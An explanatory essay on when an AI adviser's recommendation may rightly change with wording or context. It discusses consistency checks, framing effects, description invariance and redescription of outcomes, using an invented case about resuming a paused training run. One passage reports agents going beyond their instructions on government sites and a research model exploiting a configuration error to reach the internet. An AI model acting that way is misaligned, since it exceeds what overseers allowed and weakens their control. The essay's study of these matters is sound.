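# When an AI Adviser's Recommendation Should Change With Context, and When the Change Is an Error

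## Why an adviser's answer may change with the question

Strategic advice is a recommendation about which course of action to take when nobody knows how each option would turn out, such as whether to launch a product this year or next, or whether a ministry should ban a chemical or wait for another study. People now ask for such advice from large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives them. Their recommendations often depend on more than the facts of the decision. A model may favour one option when the user describes the risks as chances of failure, and the other when the user describes the same risks as chances of success. It may also answer a regulator differently from a company, or change its recommendation to match an opinion the user has mentioned in passing. Some of these changes are mistakes, but others are what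 a competent human adviser would do too, and it is difficult to tell which are which.

Evaluators, the people who test AI systems, have a practical reason to care whether an adviser's answer changes with the question. They can compare two answers immediately, whereas judging strategic advice by its outcome mostly fails because whoever follows the advice leaves the other option untried. If a company delays a launch and the year passes without trouble, nobody learns whether an early launch would have gone badly. Even a bad outcome proves little, since sensible gambles sometimes lose, and large strategic decisions are seldom repeated often enough to average the results.

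### Comparing answers that nobody can grade

Software engineers call this kind of comparison metamorphic testing. They run a program several times on related inputs and check that the outputs are related as they should be. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the method to AI systems whose answers humans cannot verify, and appears to be the first general statement of the idea for such systems. If some questions stand in a relation P that people can check, then the true answers, whatever they are, must stand in a relation Q. When a model's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong, although the evaluator cannot tell which. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage, and an evaluator can check this without knowing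 anything about football.

One of the three areas Fluri and colleagues tested, bail decisions, is close to strategic advice. A judge who jails a suspect never finds out whether that suspect would have offended on release, so there is no outcome against which to check the refusal of bail. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, the criminal records of 1,560 suspects, along with altered copies in which the record was plainly better or plainly worse. In 78 cases, 5 per cent, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. This inconsistency reveals an error even when the right bail decision is unknown.

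The other two areas were chess and forecasting. Rotating or mirroring a chess position without pawns changes nothing in the game, but Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far above human level, sometimes evaluated the two versions very differently. Such large discrepancies were rare. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent of 200,000 positions. Language models were much less consistent at forecasting. When the same question was worded in several ways, GPT-4's probabilities differed by more than 20 percentage points for 12.5 per cent of the questions, and GPT-3.5-turbo's for 30.8 per cent. Answers also vary when the same prompt is repeated, so only differences beyond that baseline show an effect of wording. In this experiment, the baseline accounted for less than a fifth of the large discrepancies.

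Forecasts have one advantage over advice: the truth eventually arrives. That allowed Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, to ask whether consistency is any guide to being right. They ran eight language models of that year through ten logical checks and measured each failure by the profit that a trader could lock in by betting against the forecaster. Suppose it gives probability p to an event and q to the event not happening. The two should sum to 1. If they do not, the trader's guaranteed profit, in a particular kind of betting market, is

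V = −2 log( √(p(1−q)) + √((1−p)q) )

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, this comes to about 0.01, the threshold at which Paleka and colleagues counted a failure. The measure rises smoothly, so a change of one or two percentage points between runs adds almost nothing to it. The same gap produces a larger profit when a probability is near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by ten points, but they yield a profit of about 0.057.

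More consistent forecasters were also more accurate. For some checks, including one on conditional probabilities, the correlation with later accuracy exceeded 0.9, while other checks gave little signal. This is encouraging for the use of consistency to judge answers that can never be compared with the truth, but it may show only that better models are better at both. The same researchers built a forecaster that corrected its own answers by answering related questions and removing the contradictions. It improved on the checks they had optimised for but not on the others, and its forecasts became no more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had earlier seen a smaller example of this problem, when an instruction that cut GPT-4's large errors on negated questions from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent was followed by a rise on reworded questions from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. Inconsistency seems to be a symptom, and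 reducing it can leave most of the underlying problem in place.

Probability theory determines which forecasts must agree, but no equally settled theory determines when two requests for advice must receive the same recommendation. Even for forecasts, Fluri and colleagues conceded that some of their rewordings might plausibly describe different events. The usual starting point for advice is description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. Well before there were language models to test, psychologists knew that people violate this principle.

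### The disease problem

In the best-known demonstration, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that under Program A "200 people will be saved", while Program B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 read the same story with the programmes reworded as C and D. Under Program C "400 people will die", while Program D offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

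| What the group read | Chose the certain programme | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (A or B) | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost (C or D) | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, so A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. The two descriptions are frames, or ways to describe the same decision. The swing from 72 to 22 per cent is a framing effect, which is a change in choice or advice caused by a change of frame. Each student saw only one version, so the results don't show any individual student contradicting themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of students like these would pick the certain programme in one frame and the gamble in the other.

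Tversky and Kahneman explained the swing by saying that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain then feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, so people prefer the sure thing. Losing 400 for certain feels worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600, so they prefer the gamble. Describing the outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved moves the reference point from everyone dead to everyone alive.

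One person may reasonably choose to save 200 people for certain, and another may reasonably risk them for a chance to save everybody. But it is hard to defend making one choice when the question mentions survivors and the other when it mentions deaths. As in the bail experiment, the fault appears only when the two answers are compared. Expertise offers little protection. Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* describes a study of two treatments for lung cancer in which more people preferred radiation to surgery when the statistics gave deaths instead of survivors. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

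Language models are easier to test than students in one respect, because an evaluator can put both versions of a question to the same model in separate sessions, and it will answer the second with no memory of the first. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Framing Matters* with moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They first recorded which of two options a model preferred, then had the scenario or the options rewritten to favour the other, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. On average, the decision flipped in 28.6 per cent of cases.

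The main experiments used three small open models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, although Hwang and colleagues reported similar patterns in larger models and in closed ones. The rewriting always pushed against the model's first preference, so an ordinary user would probably not see the 28.6 per cent flip rate. A plain paraphrase also flipped 18 to 22 per cent of decisions across the three models. Rewriting that drew attention to particular values, such as safety or free expression, flipped 36 to 47 per cent. Rewriting that only made an option more vivid flipped decisions no more often than a paraphrase did.

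The more basic problem is that the benchmark counts every change in recommendation as instability. One of its examples rewords a post "with harmful ideology" as either a post that is "unsafe for people" or a contested idea that opens a debate. The benchmark treats the underlying facts as the same in all three versions, but calling a post "unsafe" arguably makes a claim that calling it "contested" does not. An adviser that responded to that claim would not obviously be making an error.

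### Two errors

A difference between two questions is relevant if it justifies different advice. An adviser makes an unwarranted change when its recommendation changes without a relevant difference. It makes a missed change when its recommendation stays the same although a relevant difference calls for another. Anyone who recommends Program A to the first group and Program D to the second has made an unwarranted change, at least if the two wordings pose the same decision. If the scientists then revise their estimates so that the gamble is certain to save all 600 people, an adviser who still recommends Program A, which saves 200, has made a missed change.

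The bail experiment is an example of an unwarranted change, even though the two records differed in a relevant way. An additional felony may justify moving from release to detention, but not from detention to release.

Tests that count only flips don't count missed changes, so the easiest way to do well on them is never to change the answer. An adviser that ignores the question and always recommends the certain programme would have a flip rate of zero on the disease problem, but it would still recommend that programme after the scientists' revision.

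A rigid forecaster that gives every event a probability of 50 per cent can still pass many consistency checks. It passes the paraphrase check because its answer never changes, and the negation check because its forecasts for an event and its negation add up to 100 per cent. Working through the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues set out shows that it passes seven. Yet its Brier score, the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes, is exactly 0.25, which they treated as the level of random guessing. It fails three checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, which was among those that tracked accuracy best. That may be a coincidence, but it is roughly what one would expect if the useful checks are those that a fixed answer cannot satisfy.

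An evaluator needs some pairs of questions for which the advice should stay the same and others for which it should change. How to weigh unwarranted changes against missed ones is a separate problem. To build either kind of pair, the evaluator must decide beforehand which differences are relevant, and this is easier to argue about for a specific decision.

### The paused-run case

The paused-run case and its numbers are invented, but the case is modelled on a decision that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made in September 2026. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company had stopped training its latest models, its second halt in three months. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites.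 OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

OpenAI halted its frontier AI training only briefly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) traced the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It reported that OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The flaws are some evidence that resuming at once would have been riskier. Nobody will ever know whether it would have led to an incident, or what harm a much longer halt would have prevented or caused.

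In the invented version, a developer has halted a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, and asks an AI adviser whether to resume now or hold for three months. Resuming now carries a 20 per cent chance of a serious incident. Holding lowers the chance to 5 per cent. An incident would cost society 100 units, and the delay costs society 10 whether or not anything happens. The expected losses are

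- resume now: 0.20 × 100 = 20
- hold for three months: 0.05 × 100 + 10 = 15

To minimise total expected loss, the adviser should therefore recommend holding, which removes 15 units of expected harm but adds a loss of 10. The margin is small and depends on the estimated chance of an incident on resuming. If that chance is p and nothing else changes, the expected loss from resuming is 100p. When p is below 15 per cent, this is less than the total expected loss of 15 from holding, and the adviser should recommend resuming instead.

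The same question can reach the adviser in other forms. In each of these five variants, everything not mentioned stays as it was.

1. **Reworded figures.** The asker writes that resuming now has an 80 per cent chance of passing without a serious incident, and holding a 95 per cent chance.
2. **A regulator asks.** The question comes from a public authority with responsibility for the developer.
3. **An asker who states an opinion.** The developer adds that, in its own view, holding would be a mistake.
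4. **New evidence.** Tests of the repaired safeguards, finished after the halt began, lead to a different estimate of the chance of an incident on resuming.
5. **An unsettled value for delay.** The people affected disagree about how bad three months of delay would be, and no single figure can stand in for the 10.

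## When two descriptions pose the same decision

In the first variant of the paused-run case, the developer gives the chances of avoiding a serious incident instead of the chances of having one. The expected losses are the same, so an adviser that recommended holding before should apparently recommend it again. The principle of description invariance generalizes this, and most of the argument about framing effects is about the assumptions behind the principle.

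### The argument for description invariance

Theorists relied on the principle for decades without writing it down. Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, found no explicit axiom in the classic theories of rational choice that the standard framing effects would violate. These theories work out the value of an option from its possible outcomes and their probabilities, and the calculation has no place for wording. Sher and McKenzie, in the encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, describe this as a convenience for the theorist that Tversky and Kahneman turned into a requirement of rationality. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

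1. What someone should choose depends on the options: their possible outcomes, the probabilities of those outcomes, and how much the outcomes matter.
2. Equivalent descriptions present the same options, outcomes and probabilities.
3. The choice of one description over another tells the chooser nothing else that is relevant.
4. One of the options is better than the others.

Anyone who chooses differently under two equivalent descriptions must therefore have chosen a worse option at least once.

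Tversky and Kahneman supported the principle with a comparison to eyesight. If one mountain looks taller than another from the valley but shorter from the ridge, the viewer has misperceived them. By their analogy, a preference that reverses with the frame is faulty in the same way. The comparison is persuasive, but one mountain is taller than the other before anybody looks at them. It assumes that options always have an equally settled ranking, which is what the fourth premise asserts.

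McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that the third and fourth premises usually go unstated and are often false. A speaker's choice of words can reveal something relevant, and sometimes neither option is better. They also note that switching choices between frames need not be an error even for someone with a complete ranking. Both programmes in the disease problem save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors is indifferent between them and can pick the certain programme in one frame and the gamble in the other without choosing a worse option. This exception doesn't apply to the paused-run case, because holding is better by 5 units.

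### Deciding what counts as a frame

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, give the principle a simple notation. They write c(A, f) for the option that somebody chooses from the option set A under the frame f. Description invariance then requires that, for every option set A and any two frames f and g,

c(A, f) = c(A, g)

In the paused-run case, the options in A are resuming and holding. f describes each option by its chance of an incident, and g describes each by its chance of no incident. An adviser that recommends holding under f and resuming under g violates the equation.

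Deciding what can count as f is harder. Salant and Rubinstein define a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to the rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice, such as the order of candidates on a ballot or a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue. They exclude from their theory a matchmaker who has to pick a man from a set A for a particular woman f. This case fits the notation, but the choice should vary with f, because matching a man with one woman is a different outcome from matching him with another.

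The notation doesn't distinguish the woman from the casino table. Somebody has to decide which of them is relevant before applying the equation, and an evaluator wanted to use the principle to decide exactly that. Observing more choices doesn't help. Salant and Rubinstein prove that, if an observer cannot see the frames, every pattern of varying choices can be reproduced by some collection of frames. An evaluator who knows only that a model sometimes recommends holding and sometimes resuming could always attribute the difference to framing, even if the prompts had contained new evidence.

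### Four kinds of sameness

"Equivalent" can mean several things, and a pair of questions may be equivalent in one sense but not in another.

| Relation | When it holds | A pair from the paused-run case |
|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | The two texts match word for word | The developer sends the same question twice, in separate sessions |
| Logical equivalence | Each description entails the other | "A 20 per cent chance of a serious incident" and "an 80 per cent chance of no serious incident" |
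| Sameness of meaning | Either phrase can replace the other without changing what a sentence means | "Hold the run for three months" and "keep the run halted for three months" |
| Information equivalence | The speaker's choice between the descriptions reveals nothing relevant to the decision | Software picks at random whether to print the chance of an incident or the chance of none, and the adviser knows this |

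Only identical wording can be checked without judgement about language. Logical equivalence is nearly as easy to check, but logically equivalent descriptions can still differ in meaning. McKenzie and colleagues report a test by Geurts, who put the two descriptions of the certain programme into a longer sentence. It makes sense to say "it is good that 200 people will be saved", but hardly "it is good that 400 people will die", so the two descriptions are not synonymous. The reworded figures also differ in meaning by this test, since it would be odd to call a 20 per cent chance of an incident reassuring. But McKenzie and colleagues doubt that a difference in meaning matters unless the descriptions also carry different information. That seems right for advice, because how reassuring the figure sounds has no bearing on what the developer should do with the run.

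Information equivalence depends on how people choose their words. Let C be any background condition that is relevant to the decision. On the definition by Sher and McKenzie that Grüne-Yanoff quotes, two wordings v and w are information equivalent only if, for every such C,

P(C | the speaker chose v) = P(C | the speaker chose w)

Suppose C is the condition that the developer's engineers trust the repaired safeguards. If confident developers tend to quote the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, the equation fails, even though each figure entails the other. The equation holds with the random software. It can also fail for two phrases with the same meaning. A reader may take "one in five" for a rougher estimate than "20 per cent", which could matter when the recommendation changes at 15 per cent.

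Grüne-Yanoff accepts that this definition works for assessing a particular experiment, but objects that it does not specify in general when a listener is entitled to draw an inference from a speaker's wording. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the text alone whether two prompts are information equivalent, and also needs to know something about who writes such prompts and why they word them that way.

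### A principle for agents with limited knowledge

The usual statement of description invariance also does not account for what the chooser knows. Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, starts from a principle for agents who know everything and reason perfectly, then refines it four times to fit human beings. The ideal principle is that an object receives the same evaluation however it is described. For example, someone who knows that the Roman orator Cicero is also called Tully cannot consistently rate Cicero's oratory above Tully's.

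A history student who does not know that Cicero and Tully are the same man might quite reasonably admire Cicero's speeches against Catiline but be unimpressed by many of Tully's legal defences. The student is ignorant rather than incoherent, so the second version of the principle makes an exception for an agent who does not know that the two descriptions refer to the same thing.

That exception is too broad. Fisher imagines a customer who tries on a yellow dress without knowing that Givenchy made it. She would rate the fit higher if a shop assistant asked about "the Givenchy one" than if the assistant asked about "the yellow one". Her ignorance doesn't justify the difference, because she has just worn the dress and learns nothing more about its fit from the brand. The third version therefore adds two conditions. The agent must believe that the descriptions might refer to different objects,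 and those objects must differ in ways that would justify different evaluations. Unlike the customer, the student meets both conditions.

Fisher's fourth version applies the principle to descriptions as the agent interprets them in context. People rate a basketball player more highly when they read that he made 40 per cent of his shots than when they read that he missed 60 per cent. Some of them may understand these figures as "at least 40 per cent" and "at least 60 per cent". On that reading, he made 40 per cent or more of his shots in the first case and 40 per cent or less in the second, so the higher rating is reasonable. Fisher cites an experiment by Mandel that linked "at least" readings to framing effects, and other experiments showing that such readings cannot fully explain the effects.

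In the paused-run case, an "at least" reading could change the right answer. If resuming has at least an 80 per cent chance of passing without an incident, the chance of an incident is at most 20 per cent. If it is below 15 per cent and the figures for holding are unchanged, the adviser should recommend resuming. If resuming has at least a 20 per cent chance of an incident, the chance cannot be below 15 per cent.

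Even a reader who takes the numbers as exact may learn something from the wording. "Made 40 per cent" suggests that 40 per cent is a good rate compared with other players. This relative standing could count as part of the player's performance or as part of its context. Fisher leaves that question open and adds a second exception, for an agent who does not know that the context is the same under both descriptions and who could justify different evaluations if the context differed. The fifth and final version of the principle requires the same evaluation under both descriptions unless the object or its context might, on the agent's own reading, differ in a way that matters.

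### What the principle would require of a language model

Fisher wrote about people, but the final version applies fairly directly to language models. A model should give the same recommendation under both wordings unless it interprets them as describing runs or circumstances that may differ in a way that justifies different advice. To show that a model has violated this requirement, an evaluator needs to know how it interpreted each prompt.

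That is difficult to find out, because asking the model to restate the chance of an incident changes the context, and the restatement may not match whatever produced the recommendation. Fisher raises a similar problem for people, who may be unable to report how they interpreted a sentence. It is probably easier to remove the ambiguity beforehand. The evaluator can write "exactly 20 per cent" in the prompt, state how that compares with other runs, and explain that a standard form determined the wording. Fisher similarly advises experimenters to rule out other readings before they claim to have found a violation.

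But the principle is also too lenient for judging an adviser, because it takes the agent's beliefs as given. Fisher sets aside whether the student ought to have found out who Tully was. Suppose a model overlooks a "no" and reads the reworded figures as an 80 per cent chance of an incident on resuming and a 95 per cent chance on holding. The expected losses would then be 80 for resuming and 0.95 × 100 + 10 = 105 for holding, so the model would recommend resuming. That advice is consistent with the model's reading of the figures, but it is still wrong. An evaluator has to require both a competent reading and a consistent response to it.

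### Letting the decision maker judge

Kahneman proposed a test that lets the decision maker, rather than an expert, judge whether two descriptions pose the same decision. In this reflection test, the decision maker sees both versions of a problem and considers whether the differences between them justify different choices. If they don't, the choices should have been the same even when the person had seen only one version. The test is appealing because the standard comes from the person choosing and isn't imposed by a theorist.

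Fisher objects that comparing two versions is a different task from answering one. Someone who sees only "80 per cent" may read it as "at least 80 per cent". With "20 per cent" beside it, the same person may conclude that both numbers are exact. The later reading does not show that the earlier one was unreasonable, and people may not notice that their reading has changed. She calls this proposal speculative and says it needs evidence.

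The available evidence does not decide between them. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave 365 Princeton students one version each of several framing problems. Asking the students to justify their choices did not reduce the framing effects, and students who enjoyed demanding thought were no less susceptible. In a second study, participants answered both versions. Those who enjoyed demanding thought were again no less influenced by the version they saw first, but their answers were more consistent across the two. LeBoeuf and Shafir concluded that thinking helps people follow a principle once they can detect that it applies. Seeing one version may also have changed how these participants read the other.

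An evaluator could run the reflection test on a language model by placing both versions in one session. But the model could then repeat its first answer, so agreement between the two answers would be weak evidence that two users who each sent one version would get the same recommendation.

### What people say about their own inconsistency

Kahneman and Tversky claimed that people who notice their conflicting answers want to be consistent. They offered anecdotes but no data for this, as McKenzie and colleagues point out.

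Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, gave 31 psychology students nine pairs of problems, keeping the two problems in each pair apart. She then showed them each pair together and asked whether the situations should be treated the same way or differently. On the disease problem, 65 per cent had answered the two versions differently, but only 10 per cent said the versions should be treated differently. This supports Kahneman and Tversky, although the students answered on a ten-point scale, so some of the inconsistency may have been slight.

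Students defended their different answers to other pairs. In one, they said how often they would play tennis with a painful elbow, depending on whether they had paid for a club membership. About three quarters gave different answers, and about as many said that the situations called for different treatment. In economic theory, a payment already made is irrelevant, but most of these students evidently disagreed. Frisch called this a pseudo framing effect because the students stood by the difference.

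Her 1993 study gave less support to Kahneman and Tversky, even on the disease problem. According to McKenzie and colleagues, among participants who showed a framing effect, 69 per cent in one experiment and only 47 per cent in another said that both versions should be treated the same. These percentages exclude participants who had been consistent, while the 10 per cent from 1989 includes them, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

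McKenzie and colleagues also summarise three experiments of their own, then in preparation, which tested whether people come to accept description invariance after hearing the arguments for and against it.

- **A doctor's wording.** Participants read about a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80 per cent of patients or that 20 per cent remain sick. A pie chart made the equivalence obvious. Just over half thought it would be in the patient's interest to be influenced by the wording. Hearing an argument for invariance, one against it, or both made no significant difference.
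- **Ground beef.** Participants rated how fatty beef was when a label called it "85% lean" and when it said "15% fat", and 45 per cent gave different ratings. With the labels side by side, 15 per cent of participants revised their ratings. Asked how reasonable it was to rate the beef differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6, those who had done so gave an average of 6.4 and the others 3.3. After both arguments, only 2 per cent changed their ratings, and the overall average for reasonableness rose from 4.7 to 5.4.
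- **The disease problem.** In a slightly modified version, 71 per cent chose the certain programme when the wording mentioned lives saved and 55 per cent when it mentioned deaths. About a fifth of participants switched between the frames. On a scale from −3 to 3, switchers rated different responses at 1.3 for reasonableness and the others at 0.1, and the arguments left these ratings virtually unchanged. The results cover only the 53 per cent of participants who passed a comprehension question.

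People who have just given two different answers have a motive to call that reasonable, so the higher ratings from switchers are weak evidence that switching was justified. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that their results may depend on how they worded the arguments, and note that Nielsen and Rehbeck reached rather different results using another approach. Still, the experiments make it hard to claim that nearly everyone accepts description invariance on reflection. An evaluator who relied on the reflection test would get different verdicts from different people about the same pair of questions.

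### An audit that changes one word

One response is to test only pairs whose logical relation is beyond dispute. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) used minimal pairs rather than paraphrases, because two paraphrases can legitimately be read differently, and a changed answer would then not be evidence of failure. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might spare his daughter a permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store".

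Sixteen models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four small open models with one to four billion parameters, answered 14 such dilemmas. Two further versions of each dilemma also stated the goal, as in "He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store". Each model answered every version 30 times, giving about 27,000 answers in all.

The two simple proposals are opposed, so the model isn't required to give the same reply to both. Anyone who agrees that the man should rob the store must disagree that he should not. But someone can disagree that he should not without agreeing that he should, because both proposals are false if the robbery is permissible but not required. Elkins and Chun nevertheless counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the action, and described the result as an upper bound on genuine endorsement.

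| Models | Agreed with "should" | Disagreed with "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

The small models gave much the same response to opposite proposals. If they agreed with 24 per cent of the "should" proposals, they disagreed with 76 per cent, which is almost exactly how often they disagreed with the "should not" proposals. Their result therefore only looks like a dramatic reversal in favour of the action. A model would produce it if it ignored the word "not", or if it tended to disagree with any proposal. A model that ignored "not" would be useless as an adviser, but it would satisfy Fisher's principle, because it would give the same answer to two proposals it treated as the same.

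Under human coding, the apparent reversal became a smaller change in the opposite direction, although the sample was small. Two annotators labelled 198 answers by the position each one took. Of the 102 answers that the simple count treated as endorsing the action, 39 did not endorse it, and 25 of those 39 opposed it overall. By the annotators' labels, endorsement across all models fell from 34 per cent under "should" to 26 per cent under "should not", whereas the simple count, averaged over the 16 models, rose from about 28 to about 42 per cent.

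Elkins and Chun dismiss the idea that models disagreed with both proposals because they treated the action as permissible but not required. The annotators found that position in only one of the 198 answers. However, the annotators labelled another 12 as uncertain and 11 as refusals, and an unsure respondent who can only agree or disagree could also reject both proposals without contradiction.

The largest swing in the audit, from 24 to 100 per cent for the small models, comes from the version "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". This version changes the goal and adds a condition, and Elkins and Chun do not attribute its effect to negation alone. Their overall instability index is the gap between a model's highest and lowest endorsement rates across all four versions, including this one. The index ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 to 0.86 for Phi-4-mini, one of the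 small models, and for every model it exceeded what random variation would produce. A version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering scored 0.20, against 0.47 for the version that does not. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the answers are hard to score whichever model gives them.

The paused-run case allows a stricter version of the test. The developer has only two options, and holding has the lower expected loss. An adviser that aims to minimise that loss should disagree with "The developer should resume now" and agree with "The developer should not resume now". Rejecting both would be defensible only if neither option were better.

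## Which differences are allowed to matter

Fisher's principle excuses an adviser for giving different advice on two descriptions if it reads them as referring to circumstances that may differ in a way that justifies the change. The principle doesn't specify which differences those are. If any difference will do, no adviser is ever inconsistent, because no two questions are the same in every respect. Philosophers and economists ran into this problem when they tried to say what makes a person's choices consistent.

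### A polite guest and a reluctant mountaineer

A guest may take one of two pieces of fruit, and the host will eat the other. Given a big apple and an orange, the guest takes the big apple. Given an orange and a small apple, the guest takes the orange. But given the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) credits this example to the economist Amartya Sen. The choices form a cycle, so they seem to violate transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Yet the guest has done nothing unreasonable. Taking the big apple is rude when it leaves the host with the small one, and describing the option only as "the big apple" omits what the host is left with.

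In a related example of Sen's, a diner takes nothing rather than take the last apple in the basket, but would take that same apple if there were another beside it. This violates a common condition on rational choice, which says that adding an option should not make someone choose a different option they had turned down before. The second apple changes nothing about the first except what it means to take it. Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

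The philosopher John Broome invented a character called Maurice, whose preferences have the same structure.

| Maurice chooses between | He prefers | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Home and Rome | Home | Visiting cities bores him |
| Rome and mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
| Mountaineering and home | Mountaineering | Staying home would be cowardly |

Maurice doesn't think it is cowardly to choose Rome over mountaineering, because that choice makes him look cultured. The cycle in his preferences disappears if staying home when he could have visited Rome and staying home when he could have gone mountaineering count as different outcomes. He ranks staying home instead of visiting Rome first, visiting Rome second, mountaineering third, and staying home instead of mountaineering last.

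This seems a fair description of what Maurice cares about, but the same device works for people with no sensible reason at all. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of how he feels about each share when he sees it next to another. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb is as consistent as Maurice. The recipe is completely general. Write A ≻ B for a preference for A over B, and A_B for option A when the alternative is B. Then

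A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A becomes A_B ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A_C

and the cycle has gone, whatever A, B and C are.

Framing effects can be defended in the same way. Suppose a model recommends holding the paused run when it reads the chances of an incident (f) and resuming when it reads the chances of no incident (g). A defender could count the frame as part of each option. One option set would then contain holding-under-f and resuming-under-f, and the other would contain holding-under-g and resuming-under-g. Description invariance compares choices from a single set A, so it would no longer apply.

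### Broome's argument

Broome used Maurice against a view about rationality that descends from David Hume. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, distinguishes extreme Humeans, who believe that no preferences are ever irrational, from moderate ones, who believe that only certain combinations of preferences are. In outline, the argument against the moderates runs as follows:

1. No preference is irrational by itself. Preferences are irrational only in combination, for example when they form a cycle.
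2. Splitting an option into finer ones, according to the alternative, can remove any cycle.
3. If every such split is legitimate, no set of choices can violate transitivity, and the requirement is empty.
4. To prevent this, a theory of rationality must either rule out some splits or require people to be indifferent between some of the options that result.
5. Either restriction implies that certain preferences are irrational by themselves, which contradicts the first premise.

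A moderate Humean must therefore give up the first premise or accept that consistency places no limits on the choices people actually face.

Mamou rejects the fifth premise, arguing that decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything the chooser cares about and doesn't assess whether that description is right. Maurice's preferences are irrational if he says the three plain options capture everything that matters to him, but rational if he says cowardice matters too. Mamou proposes a separate theory to decide which descriptions are acceptable. Mamou also applies the same point to the disease problem, where calling people inconsistent assumes that "be saved" and "not die" describe the same thing to them.

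This may rescue the moderate Humean, but it only moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. As Filipović points out, Herb could sincerely include his feelings about each pair of shares in his description, and the separate theory would then need a reason to exclude them. Likewise, before an evaluator can apply description invariance to two prompts, somebody has to decide what belongs in the description of the decision.

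### Two ways to restrict redescription

Broome offered two remedies. Under his principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under his requirement of indifference, any difference can make two outcomes distinct, but people must rank them equally unless something justifies a preference.

Both remedies lead to the same verdicts. If cowardice is a good reason for Maurice to care how he came to stay home, he may distinguish his two ways of staying home and prefer one of them. If it isn't, the principle of individuation treats them as one outcome, and his preferences are cyclic again. The requirement of indifference still counts them as two outcomes but requires Maurice to rank them equally, which he fails to do because he ranks one first and the other last. The same reasoning applies to holding the paused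 run. An adviser may count holding after a prompt that quoted failures and holding after a prompt that quoted successes as one option or two, but it has no reason to prefer one to the other unless the wording bears on how the run would go.

Broome's test for a good reason is whether the difference changes how good the outcome is. According to Filipović, Broome also rejected a redescription in a case where comparing an option with different alternatives only brought different considerations to mind. The same reasoning seems to apply to ordinary framing effects. An adviser may consider a smooth restart when told of an 80 per cent chance of success and an accident when told of a 20 per cent chance of failure, but the risk is the same in both cases.

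Other cases are less clear. Filipović changes Maurice's story so that, if he stayed home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down the real ones. We apparently can't decide whether feeling silly makes staying home a worse outcome until we know whether it is reasonable for Maurice to mind it. If it is, we also have to explain why Herb's dislike of Fiat next to Volkswagen doesn't count. I don't think this refutes Broome's remedies, since a correct principle can be hard to apply, but it does mean that an evaluator can't apply them without making value judgements.

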